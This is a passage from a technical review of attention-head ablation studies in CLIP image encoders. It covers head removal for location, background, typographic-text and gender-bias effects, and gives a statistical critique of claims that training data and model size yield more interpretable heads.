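The high-scoring group is always larger, though. In the LAION-trained ViT-L/14, it has 21 heads and the other group has 3. Dividing each drop by the number of heads removed roughly corrects for this, and removing high-scoring heads still causes a larger drop per head in 32 of the 42 comparisons. Several of these are close to ties, and the division assumes that the effects of separate heads simply add up. After the correction, the difference between the groups is smaller and less regular than in the raw drops.

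Madasu and colleagues also removed random sets of the same number of heads, averaging over five draws, and this did much less damage than removing the high-scoring heads. They don't mention matching the sets by layer. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the last layer, half of all the heads there. A random set of ten would contain an average of 1.6 last-layer heads if it were drawn from the other heads in the last four layers, or 0.4 if it were drawn from all the other heads in the model. Part of the difference in damage could therefore come from which layers the heads are in rather than what they track.

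The position of the removed heads could also explain some of the difference between model sizes. The Large models lost little accuracy on most of the datasets, and Madasu and colleagues suggest that these models spread information over more heads. But the Large models also lost a smaller share of their last-layer heads (three and five of 16, compared with six of 12 in both ViT-B/16 models). Position can't explain everything, since none of the six damaging low-scoring heads in the LAION-trained ViT-B/16 is in the last layer. A fairer control would match the random heads by layer and by how much their outputs vary between images.

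On Oxford Pets, the Large models did slightly better after either the high-scoring or the low-scoring heads were removed. The LAION-trained model's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.1% without its high-scoring heads and to 57.2% without its low-scoring ones. Accuracy on a single task therefore doesn't fully measure what a head contributes.

### Removing the heads for one concept

If a head tracks location, removing it should hurt performance on tasks that depend on location and not affect other tasks. This is a stricter test than comparing overall drops in performance, because general damage to the model would not produce that pattern.

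Madasu and colleagues tested head removal on Country-211, where the model has to name the country where a photograph was taken. Removing the high-scoring location heads from a ViT-B/16 cut accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The starting accuracy is that of OpenAI's model, which fell to 10.72% when it lost all ten high-scoring heads. Only one of these ten is labelled "Locations" (L11.H6), and two more are labelled "Settings". One to three heads therefore account for 8.7 of the 12.1 points lost, which is strong evidence of specialisation.

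The Large models show a similar contrast between tasks. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has 16 high-scoring heads, nine of them labelled "Locations". With all 16 removed, the model lost 8.7 points on Country-211 but only 0.7 on CIFAR-10. Country-211 is much harder, so the model's answers there probably have smaller margins and change more easily. However, with the 11 low-scoring heads removed instead, the model lost only 1.3 points on Country-211.

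The corresponding test for objects is weaker. In a ViT-B/32, removing object heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 86.02%, while removing location heads lowered it to 87.02% and removing colour heads to 87.22%. The groups may differ in size, since OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has three high-scoring object heads, two for locations and one for colours. The starting accuracy of 87.6% also differs from that of both ViT-B/32 models in the main results (75.68% and 72.07%), and the study doesn't explain why.

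### Background heads and misleading scenery

Removing a specialised head can also help if the property it tracks is misleading. The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. A model that relies on the background will misclassify a waterbird on land. The key measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

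Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, picked out the heads for geography and type of place, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported only the best trial.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Without location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |
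| Best of five random trials | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

The control is strict because it uses the best random trial, and removing the location heads still improved all three models by more. The measure is unstable, though, since removing one random set of heads raised the ViT-L/14's score by ten points. In the ViT-B/16, the best random trial produced more than half of the improvement seen with the location heads, which makes that result much less convincing than the ViT-L/14 result.

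A whole head may be too coarse a unit to remove. Gentile and colleagues repeated the test on a ViT-L/14 but removed only the individual writing directions that SITH, their weight-based method, had linked to backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, compared with 68.0% when they zeroed the whole heads that TextSpan identifies. Removing the same number of random directions lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% with SITH and 81.8% with TextSpan. SITH's small advantage suggests that the background heads also carry some information that helps classify birds.

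The 68.0% for TextSpan is lower than the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues reported for the same kind of model. Gentile and colleagues used zero ablation, while the original study used mean ablation, which may explain the difference.

### Heads that read text in images

CLIP can misclassify a picture of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" is written across it. If particular heads process the written text, suppressing them should restore the correct classification without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

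Two 2026 studies by the same group tested the effect of removing heads. The earlier one, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* by Liu, Ye and colleagues, looked for heads that respond to patches with inserted text. It probed each head with random directions, whereas the later study trained a dictionary of features. It then made the class token in the selected heads attend only to itself, which cuts each head off from the image patches but leaves its other output in place.

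The effects were large in all five models tested, which ranged from a ViT-B/16 to a ViT-bigG/14. On a set of photographs with misleading handwritten labels (RTA-100), the ViT-H/14 named the object correctly 53.4% of the time before the intervention and 76.2% after. The share of cases in which it named the written word instead fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. General damage to the model would probably lower both numbers, so the rise in one and the fall in the other are good evidence that the heads carry information about written text.

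In the later study, Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy on ordinary photographs fell when they removed heads. When they selected heads by their response to inserted text, average accuracy across the same five models fell from 81.5% to 81.1% on 100 ImageNet classes and rose from 55.1% to 70.8% on RTA-100. With their other selection rule, based on finding features whose top images have little in common, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.0 point.

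Neither result has a random set of heads as a control. The closest substitute is a comparison with *Dyslexify*, an older method that redirects attention in the same way but selects heads by how strongly they attend to text. In the earlier study, it averaged 67.0% on RTA-100, against 71.7% for the new selection. Both are far above the starting point, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on exactly which heads are selected, as long as they are chosen for their relation to text.

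### Social bias

Madasu and colleagues report that high-scoring heads also contribute to social bias. They had the models rank face photographs from the FairFace dataset by how well each matched neutral prompts for 104 occupations. They measured bias with MaxSkew, the logarithm of how over-represented the most favoured group is among the top 900 images. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the high-scoring heads lowered MaxSkew from 64.61 to 55.55 for race and from 40.19 to 38.21 for gender.

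Across the six models, 11 of the 12 values fell, though most changed by less than three points. The race value for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rose from 59.28 to 59.75, which contradicts the study's statement that the reductions hold across all models. On SocialCounterfactuals, a second set of images, the gender skew of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 4.05 to 1.22.

The bias results don't show that high-scoring heads carry more bias than others, because they include no comparison with removing random or low-scoring heads. A model that ranked faces at random would show almost no skew, so any damage that weakens the link between prompts and images could reduce skew. Racial skew fell most in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which also lost a lot of accuracy.

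A narrower study has the missing control. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, examined a LAION-trained ViT-L/14 on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which for two groups is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

where N is the number of people with a given true occupation and χ² measures how far the predictions for men and women differ from what one would expect if gender made no difference. V is 0 if both groups get the same mix of predictions and 1 if the predictions reveal gender perfectly.

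Yasser and colleagues looked for candidate heads by averaging each head's output over the photographs of an occupation and comparing the result with texts for that occupation and for demographic groups. They identified four candidate heads for gender. Mean-ablating these four heads lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. When ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original four were ablated instead, V averaged 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

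Two selection thresholds had been tuned to minimise V on the same photographs, which gave the selected heads an advantage over the random sets. But the reduction is more than nine times the spread across the random sets, so tuning is unlikely to account for all of it.

Most of the effect on the strongest stereotypes comes from a single head, L23.H4. The intact model classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Removing L23.H4 alone raised the share of female doctors correctly classified as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3% and lowered V for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237. The share of male doctors correctly classified barely changed.

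This head is one of the best-supported cases of specialisation because the weights, the descriptions and the ablation all agree. In the same kind of model, it has a CCS of 5 with the label "People", and SITH describes it as reading women and writing men. Removing it changes predictions about men and women.

A specialised head isn't necessarily safe to remove. Removing all four heads raised accuracy for doctors by 7.6 points but lowered it for nurses by 5.4. Among craftspeople, removing L23.H4 raised the share of women recognised from 31.6% to 39.2% but lowered the share of men from 41.5% to 38.6%, because the head had supplied a cue that was right for some people and wrong for others.

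The result for age was different. The same method selected three heads, including L23.H4, but removing them lowered V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. For guards, the occupation with the strongest age bias, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247, though this result is based on only 29 older people. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age information is spread more widely through the model, or that their text-based search is poor at finding it.

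### Choosing heads by task

The experiments described so far test what the heads for a given concept do. Other experiments start from a task and identify which heads it needs, without labeling the heads.

In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile and colleagues kept the direct contributions of only 5% of the heads, or 19 of the 384 in a LAION-trained ViT-L/14, and set all other terms in the image vector to zero. They ranked the heads in three ways: by how well a head's output correlated with the full image vector, by the same correlation restricted to directions that matter for the task, and by how well the head classified labelled images on its own.

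Averaged over ten datasets, the 19 heads reached an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the full model and 0.33 for 19 random heads. All 384 heads without the MLPs reached 0.62. A small, well-chosen set of heads was therefore as accurate as the full model, and the remaining heads sometimes lowered accuracy.

Most of the gain comes from handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). With heads selected for the task, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.84 on MNIST and from 0.41 to 0.57 on SVHN. The intact model evidently contains good information about digits, which other components obscure. Average accuracy on the other eight datasets fell from 0.75 to 0.73, so the discarded terms were slightly useful for ordinary objects and scenes.

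The retained heads still received inputs computed by the full model, and only the other heads' terms in the final sum were missing, so the test doesn't show that a network of 19 heads would work. The set of retained heads also changes from task to task, so the result doesn't mean that the other 95% of heads are useless.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, searched the whole image encoder for heads that do harm. Their method weakens a head without removing it. They multiply the attention that every token pays to image patches by 0.1 and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If the class token originally gave itself a weight of a, its new weight is

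$$\frac{a}{a + 0.1\,(1-a)}$$

For a = 0.2, this is 0.71, so the patches' share drops from 80% to 29%.

They first suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese version of CLIP in turn and measured how well the model found the right image for a caption. Suppressing the most harmful head raised average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Picking the best of 144 results on one set of images exaggerates the benefit, but suppressing all the individually harmful heads together also raised recall on a separate test set, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

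Lin and colleagues used an automated search to find the best combination of heads to suppress, and found that effective combinations typically include 30% to 40% of all heads. On the English test set MS COCO, suppressing these heads raised the average recall of a LAION-trained ViT-B from 58.9% to 61.5%, and larger models improved by similar amounts. A third or more of the heads can apparently lose most of their access to the image without hurting performance on this task.

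The search used 1,000 image-caption pairs, so it is effectively light training for one kind of task. On pictures of code, calculations and text for translation, the ViT-B ranked the right image first for 14.6% of captions, down from 17.1%. Heads that add noise when the model searches photographs may help with other material. Lin and colleagues don't report what the suppressed heads track, so it is unclear whether specialised heads are more or less likely to be harmful.

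### A contrast from a generative model

*Head Pursuit* applies the idea to models that write text, including LLaVA, which describes images and answers questions about them. It ranks heads by their relevance to a chosen concept and then rescales their outputs. Editing about 1% of the heads was enough to suppress or strengthen the concept in the model's text.

This shows that small groups of heads can also control a concept outside contrastive models. But LLaVA works differently from CLIP, which adds up its heads' outputs once and compares the sum with a caption. LLaVA produces one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change early in a sentence can alter everything after it. Rescaling can also push a head's output beyond its normal range, which removal cannot do. A large effect in LLaVA is therefore weak evidence of how much a similar head would matter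 in CLIP.

### Overlap and compensation

Several of these experiments indicate that multiple heads jointly track the same property. The clearest figures come from the earlier study of text-reading heads, which varied the selection threshold in ViT-H/14.

| Heads suppressed | Object named correctly | Written word named instead | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4 | 42.0 | – |
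| 4 | 66.5 | 27.1 | 83.9 |
| 15 | 76.3 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| 24 | 75.9 | 14.0 | 83.2 |

Removing the four strongest heads gains 13 points. Removing the next 11 brings the gain to 23 points, and removing nine more adds nothing. Text reading in this model is concentrated in a small part of its 512 heads, but no single head is responsible for it.

The gender heads also seem to overlap. Removing the four heads one at a time changed V for doctors by −0.162, −0.044, −0.043 and +0.003, which adds up to −0.246. Removing all four together changed it by only −0.187. V is not strictly additive, so the totals could differ anyway, but a shortfall is expected if some of the heads carry the same information.

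Overlap differs from compensation. Two heads overlap if both supply the same information in the intact model. A later head compensates if it changes its own output after an earlier one has gone. Researchers could separate the two by measuring the loss twice: once after replacing only the head's term in the final sum ($\Delta_{\text{direct}}$), and once after disabling the head while the model runs ($\Delta_{\text{total}}$). The difference

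$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} - \Delta_{\text{total}}$$

is positive if later components make up for part of the loss and negative if they make it worse. Both measurements would have to use the same replacement, preferably the mean.

None of these studies makes that comparison. When a test changes only the final sum, as the Waterbirds test by Gandelsman and colleagues does, every other term keeps its original value, so compensation can't occur. Disabling heads during the run allows compensation but doesn't show how much occurred. The Large models in the CCS study may have been resilient because of overlap, compensation or the smaller share of last-layer heads removed.

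This limits what single-head ablations can show about the effect of training data. If a larger training set led a model to split the same information about location among more heads, each head would matter less on its own, even though the model tracked location just as well. To compare two models fairly, researchers would have to remove all the heads for a concept from each model and check how much of its ability to track that concept remains.

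## Comparisons of released models trained on different data

The claim that larger and more diverse training sets give more concept-tracking heads is based on six released models. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu and colleagues computed the Concept Consistency Score (CCS) for the late heads of three OpenAI and three OpenCLIP models. A head's CCS is the number of its five descriptions that fit its label. They report that models trained on sets such as LAION-2B tend to have a larger share of heads with the top score of 5. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B has the largest share (32.8%) and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 the smallest (16.7%).

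Those two models differ in size as well as data, so comparing models of the same size is more useful. The table converts the published shares into numbers of heads, out of 48 for a Base model and 64 for a Large one.

| Model | Training data | Score 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 5 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 22.9% |
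| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 25.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 21 | 32.8% |

OpenAI's model has fewer top-scoring heads in every pair, by three, three and five. Madasu and colleagues conclude from the ViT-B/32 pair that the composition of the dataset "significantly affects" how many interpretable heads emerge, but they report no statistical test.

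The head counts also weaken one of Madasu and colleagues' arguments about weak alignment. They cite the 0.021 of heads that score 0 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 as a sign of weak alignment and call the 0.016 in the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 low, but each fraction represents a single head. The comparison was among the main results in the first version of the study and is in an appendix in the later version, with the same numbers and conclusions.

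### Differences of three to five heads

A two-proportion test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap of a given size. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of top-scoring heads in two groups of n heads, and $\bar{p}$ is the share in both groups together, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})/n}}$$

The three OpenAI models have 34 top-scoring heads out of 160 (21.3%), and the three OpenCLIP models have 45 out of 160 (28.1%). If the training data made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time (z = 1.43, p ≈ 0.15). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, OpenCLIP minus OpenAI, runs from −2.5 to 16.3 percentage points. Tested separately, the three pairs have p-values of 0.44, 0.47 and 0.33.

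This test wrongly treats the heads in a model as independent, when they all share one training run, with its random starting point and order of images. If some runs produce clearer heads than others, 48 heads from one run contain less information than 48 heads from 48 runs, and the true p-value is higher than 0.15. But once one head tracks colour, others may be less likely to, which would make the counts vary less than expected by chance. Scoring several runs of the same recipe would show which effect is stronger, but the study has only one run of each recipe.

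If each training run counts as one observation, there are three pairs, and all three differ in the same direction. That would happen a quarter of the time if each pair were equally likely to differ in either direction.

A comparison this small would usually miss a real effect. To detect a difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

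$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

heads. For the ViT-B/16 pair, with shares of 10/48 and 13/48, n is about 730, or 15 training runs for each dataset. With only one run each, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size is about 11%.

Even a slight correlation between heads in the same run raises the required number of runs by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where m is the number of heads per run and ρ is the correlation. For m = 48 and ρ = 0.02, the required number almost doubles, to nearly 30 runs for each dataset.

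Training fifteen models per dataset takes a lot of compute but is feasible. At 13 billion samples seen, 30 runs of a ViT-B/16 would take about as much compute as seven runs of a ViT-L/14.

### Other thresholds

Madasu and colleagues base their claim about training data mainly on heads with a perfect score, but the results differ at lower thresholds. In the next table, the first number in each cell is for OpenAI's model and the second is for the OpenCLIP model.

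| Measure | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads scoring 5 | 8 / 11 | 10 / 13 | 16 / 21 | 34 / 45 |
| Heads scoring 4 or more | 23 / 21 | 24 / 25 | 29 / 40 | 76 / 86 |
| Heads scoring 3 or more | 36 / 30 | 38 / 37 | 42 / 54 | 116 / 121 |
| Heads scoring 2 or more | 44 / 40 | 44 / 42 | 53 / 61 | 141 / 143 |
| Mean score | 3.29 / 3.02 | 3.40 / 3.38 | 3.13 / 3.73 | 3.26 / 3.41 |

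OpenAI's model leads in both Base pairs and the LAION-trained model leads in the Large pair, both at a threshold of 3 and by mean score. The DataComp model has more heads than its OpenAI counterpart at both ends of the scale, with 11 against 8 scoring 5 and 5 against 1 scoring 0, so whether its heads look better or worse overall depends on the threshold.

A perfect score is less likely than a score of 3 to arise by chance, but counting only perfect scores ignores three quarters of the heads. If better data made heads more consistent in general, the whole distribution of scores should move upwards, but this happens only in the Large pair.

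That pair is the best evidence for the claim. The LAION-trained ViT-L/14 has the higher count at every threshold, and the difference of 12 heads at a threshold of 3 has a p-value of 0.014 in the same simple test. But this difference is the most extreme of the 12 comparisons in the table (three pairs at four thresholds), so the p-value exaggerates how surprising it is. The comparison also relies on only one training run per dataset.

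### A recount without vague labels

Some top scores come from labels such as "Descriptive", which fit almost any text. The study lists the label of every head that scores 5, so readers can exclude such labels.

| Top-scoring heads (OpenAI / OpenCLIP) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 8 / 11 | 10 / 13 | 16 / 21 | 34 / 45 |
| Without "Descriptive", "Descriptions" and "Visual" | 6 / 11 | 8 / 9 | 15 / 17 | 29 / 37 |
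| Also without "Objects" and "Subjects" | 3 / 4 | 7 / 7 | 12 / 15 | 22 / 26 |

Excluding the three vaguest labels shrinks the overall gap from 11 heads to 8 and raises the p-value to 0.27. The ViT-B/32 gap grows, because the DataComp model has none of these labels. But 7 of that model's 11 top-scoring heads are labelled "Objects" or "Subjects", which are also very broad. Excluding those two labels as well reduces the overall gap to 4 heads, with a p-value of 0.53.

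The second step is stricter than it needs to be, since a head whose texts all name objects may really respond to objects. Some of the remaining heads aren't specific, such as "Creative" and "Stylistic" in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and "Themes" and "Aesthetics" in the LAION-trained one. Without these four, the two models are still level, at five heads each.

Vague labels such as "Diverse" and "Varied" can also lower a head's score. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has six low-scoring heads with such a label, and the LAION-trained one has one. If ChatGPT had labelled all seven "Descriptive" and the judges had accepted every text, the two models would have tied at 22 top-scoring heads, and the gap at a threshold of 3 would have fallen from 12 heads to 7. Relabelling the Base models in the same way would widen their gaps in favour of OpenCLIP, so vague labels don't consistently bias the comparison against OpenAI. However,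 the labeller's choice of word can create or remove differences as large as those between the datasets.

The Large models differ more clearly in the variety of their labels. After both exclusions, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has 12 top-scoring heads, nine for locations and the others for colours, animals and expressions. The LAION-trained model has 15 such heads with nine different labels, including letters, shapes, patterns, people and landscapes. Perhaps training on LAION-2B spread the late heads over more concepts without adding many consistent heads. But the study doesn't give labels for heads that score 2 or 4, which make up 24 of the 64 in OpenAI's model, so some of the missing concepts may be among those heads. The count also depends on how the labels are worded, since "Landscapes" could easily have been "Locations".

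### The conflict with the 2024 scores

In an earlier comparison of the same six models, Madasu and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite for the Base models. Their association score has the same threshold as a CCS of 3 or more, but they judged the texts by hand. Their entanglement score is lower when fewer heads share a label.

| Model | Association score (2024) | Heads that pass | Heads with a CCS of 3 or more (2025) | Entanglement score (2024) |
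|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 21 of 48 | 36 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.145 | 7 of 48 | 30 | 0.520 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.354 | 17 of 48 | 38 | 0.500 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 0.166 | 8 of 48 | 37 | 0.541 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.453 | 29 of 64 | 42 | 0.359 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 0.562 | 36 of 64 | 54 | 0.343 |

By the 2024 scores, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has three times as many aligned heads as the DataComp model, and its ViT-B/16 has twice as many as the LAION-trained one. The simple test gives p-values of 0.002 and 0.04 for these gaps, so they are stronger evidence than any difference in top scores within a pair. Across all three pairs, OpenAI's models have 67 aligned heads and their counterparts have 51. Taken alone, the 2024 study would suggest that the OpenCLIP training sets gave fewer aligned heads in small models and more in large ones. Madasu and colleagues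 noted this reversal themselves in 2024.

In both studies, at the same threshold, OpenAI leads in the Base pairs and LAION in the Large pair, but the sizes of the leads differ. In the ViT-B/16 pair, OpenAI leads by nine heads on the 2024 scores and by one on CCS. Among the six models, the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 ranks first and the DataComp model last in both studies, but OpenAI's ViT-L/14 falls from second to fifth. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.49.

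The change in labels may explain part of this. The 2024 study names several heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to demonstrate a tool for exploring CLIP, and five of them also have a published label from 2025. The labels for L11.H7 (colours), L11.H4 (style) and L11.H6 (location) stay much the same. L11.H8 changes from "environment" to "Effects", and L10.H5 changes from "animals" to "Subjects" and scores 5 under the new label. A text about a bridge or a crowd would not match "animals" but could match "Subjects". Broader labels would raise scores most in models whose heads have loosely related texts, and the two OpenCLIP Base models gained the most heads between the studies (23 and 29).

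The differences in entanglement between datasets are small. OpenAI's model has four fewer heads with a shared label in the ViT-B/32 pair, two fewer in the ViT-B/16 pair and one more in the ViT-L/14 pair.

### Which DataComp model?

The two ViT-B/32 models may differ in more than the source of their training data, because Madasu and colleagues don't fully identify the second one. They call it "OpenCLIP-datacomp" without naming the checkpoint (the specific set of saved weights), and they mention only OpenAI's data and LAION-2B when describing the models. OpenCLIP offers ViT-B/32 models from several scales of the DataComp benchmark, and training lasts far longer at some scales than at others.

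A reply to mikelee-dev, in *datasets for pretrained models*, a discussion on the software site GitHub, quotes the relevant part of OpenCLIP's code. It lists three ViT-B/32 checkpoints under the DataComp name:

| Scale | Samples seen | Compared with OpenAI's 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra large (XL) | 13 billion | About the same |
| Medium (M) | 128 million | About a hundredth |
| Small (S) | 13 million | About a thousandth |

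The DataComp model's accuracies in the 2025 study are lower than expected for the XL model. OpenCLIP's *Benchmark Results* lists the XL model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet as 69.2%. It also lists 63.0% for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and describes this as equal to OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the XL model should be more accurate than OpenAI's. In the study, however, the DataComp model is far less accurate. It identifies the country in 4.43% of Country-211 photographs, against 17.16% for OpenAI's model. It scores 41.66% against 84.01% on Food-101, and 34.06% against 69.09% on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. A mix-up with the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B wouldn't explain the low scores, because that model reaches 65.6% on ImageNet.

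The medium-scale model is the most likely candidate. The small one saw a tenth as many samples, and such brief training seems unlikely to give 72.07% on CIFAR-10. The *OpenCLIP DataComp* collection from LAION, the group that released LAION-2B, also includes the medium and XL versions of the ViT-B/32 but not the small one. The training settings in *HQ-CLIP* (2025) confirm that the benchmark's small and medium scales both use a ViT-B/32. The next scale up uses a ViT-B/16.

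This identification is an inference from accuracy scores. A fault in the evaluation could also have lowered them, and some of the study's other numbers look odd. On Oxford Pets, the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 scores 54.1%, while the smaller ViT-B/16 trained on the same dataset scores 65.79%. But such a fault would have to affect the DataComp model far more than the other five on most of the seven classification datasets. Running the three checkpoints on Country-211 would probably show which explanation is right in an afternoon.

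If the DataComp model is the medium-scale one, the comparison between the two ViT-B/32 models contradicts the claim it is meant to support. The medium scale starts from a pool of 128 million image-text pairs. If filtering kept about 11% of them, as it did for DataComp-1B, about 14 million unique pairs would remain, compared with OpenAI's 400 million. The model with more top-scoring heads would then have trained on about a thirtieth as many unique pairs and seen about a hundredth as many samples.

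Regrouping the models by amount of data changes the totals:

| Measure | Model with less data | Model with more data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads scoring 5 | 37 | 42 | 0.52 |
| Heads scoring 3 or more | 110 | 127 | 0.03 |
| Heads that pass in the 2024 study | 53 | 65 | 0.16 |

The evidence from top scores almost disappears, but at a threshold of 3 the models with more data now do better. This is the most favourable reading of the 2025 scores for the claim about data, but it depends on an unconfirmed checkpoint and a threshold that the study didn't use for this purpose. It also wouldn't separate the amount of data from the length of training. A model that has processed 128 million samples has trained far less than the others, and its heads might become more consistent if it trained for longer on the same 14 million pairs.

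The top-scoring heads of the DataComp model also matter less to its performance. Removing all 11 lowered accuracy by between 0.06 and 3.5 points across the seven datasets, while removing the eight from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lowered it by between 3.4 and 14.6 points. The DataComp model starts with lower accuracy on most of these datasets, but its losses are smaller on all seven even as a share of starting accuracy. It therefore ranks above OpenAI's model by number of top-scoring heads, but well below it by the effect of removing them.

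Some of these heads may still track a concept. Three of the 11 are labelled "Colors". In 2024, Madasu and colleagues illustrated their tool by combining the colour heads of their DataComp-trained ViT-B/32 and searching for images similar to a picture of a tiger. The results shared the picture's orange, black and green. This is a single example, but heads could plausibly pick up colour early in training, since colour is visible in every patch and recognising it requires no knowledge of objects or places.

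### Other differences within the pairs

All the models in the two comparisons involving LAION-2B had long training, but the amount still differs. According to OpenCLIP's documentation, the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 processed 32 billion samples, counting repeats. That is about 2.5 times as many as OpenAI's model and, because the architecture is the same, about 2.5 times the compute. The LAION model made about 14 passes over its data, while OpenAI's made 32. The LAION model's extra consistent heads could come from more unique image-text pairs, longer training, less repetition or the different content of the images and captions.

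A difference in general ability is a less likely explanation for the gap in head scores, because the documentation lists the two Large models at almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.3% for LAION and 75.5% for OpenAI.

Cherti and colleagues provide independent evidence that the two sources of data lead to different models. They found that the performance of OpenAI and OpenCLIP models improves with scale at different rates, even though the architectures are identical and the training recipes similar, and they attribute this to the training data. They tested whole models on tasks such as classification and image retrieval, so their result makes it plausible that data affects attention heads but doesn't show which kind of data would produce more concept-tracking heads.

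The comparison also depends on the text encoders, because TextSpan uses each model's own, trained on the same dataset as its image encoder. Suppose two models had equally specialised colour heads, but one text encoder placed the names of colours in clearly separate directions and the other mixed them with names of fabrics. The first model's heads would get cleaner lists and higher scores. This could matter a great deal for the DataComp model if it was trained only briefly.

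Scoring the heads of each pair against labelled photographs would avoid this problem. If the gap between the LAION and OpenAI models persisted, the text encoders could not be the cause.

### Model size

In both studies, Madasu and colleagues also claim that larger models have more interpretable heads. They based this on association and entanglement scores in 2024. In 2025, they concluded that models with more capacity and richer training data tend to have higher concept consistency. Testing the effect of size alone requires holding the data source constant, which is possible for three OpenAI models and two trained on LAION-2B.

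| Share of heads | B/32, OpenAI | B/16, OpenAI | L/14, OpenAI | B/16, LAION-2B | L/14, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS of 5 | 16.7% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 32.8% |
| CCS of 3 or more | 75.0% | 79.2% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| Association score (2024) | 43.7% | 35.4% | 45.3% | 16.6% | 56.2% |

The share of top-scoring heads rises slightly with model size in both families. The ViT-L/14's share is higher than the ViT-B/16's by 4 percentage points for OpenAI (p = 0.61) and 6 for LAION (p = 0.51). At a threshold of 3, however, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has the lowest share in its family. It also has the lowest mean score, 3.13, and 17% of its heads score 0 or 1, compared with 8% in each OpenAI Base model.

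The 2024 scores show almost no difference between OpenAI's largest and smallest models. For the LAION models, the share of aligned heads rises from 17% to 56%, far more than chance would explain, but by CCS at the same threshold it rises only from 77% to 84%. Because the effect of model size shrinks this much when the labels and judges change, it may have more to do with the scoring than with the heads.

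The comparison also puts Base models at a disadvantage because both studies examine the last four layers of each model. Four layers are a third of a Base model's 12 but only a sixth of a Large model's 24, so the Base samples include heads relatively further from the output, which tend to have less clear descriptions. Using the published lists to count only the last two layers of the Base models would correct for this.

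| Heads with a CCS of 5 in the last sixth of the layers | OpenAI | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 8 of 24 (33.3%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 16 of 64 (25.0%) | 21 of 64 (32.8%) |

When compared at equal relative depth, the ViT-L/14 no longer leads the ViT-B/16 in either family. Relative depth may not be the right basis for comparison, since the last four layers may serve similar functions in any model, but the claim about size depends on which basis is used.

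The entanglement scores support the claim better. The Large models score 0.34 and 0.36, while the four Base models range from 0.44 to 0.54. A larger set of heads would share labels more often by chance, so counting more heads does not explain the Large models' lower scores. The lower scores suggest that late heads in larger models have more varied roles, or at least more varied descriptions. The 2024 study wrongly describes OpenAI's larger model as more entangled than its smaller ones, although the larger model has the lowest score of the three in the study's own table.

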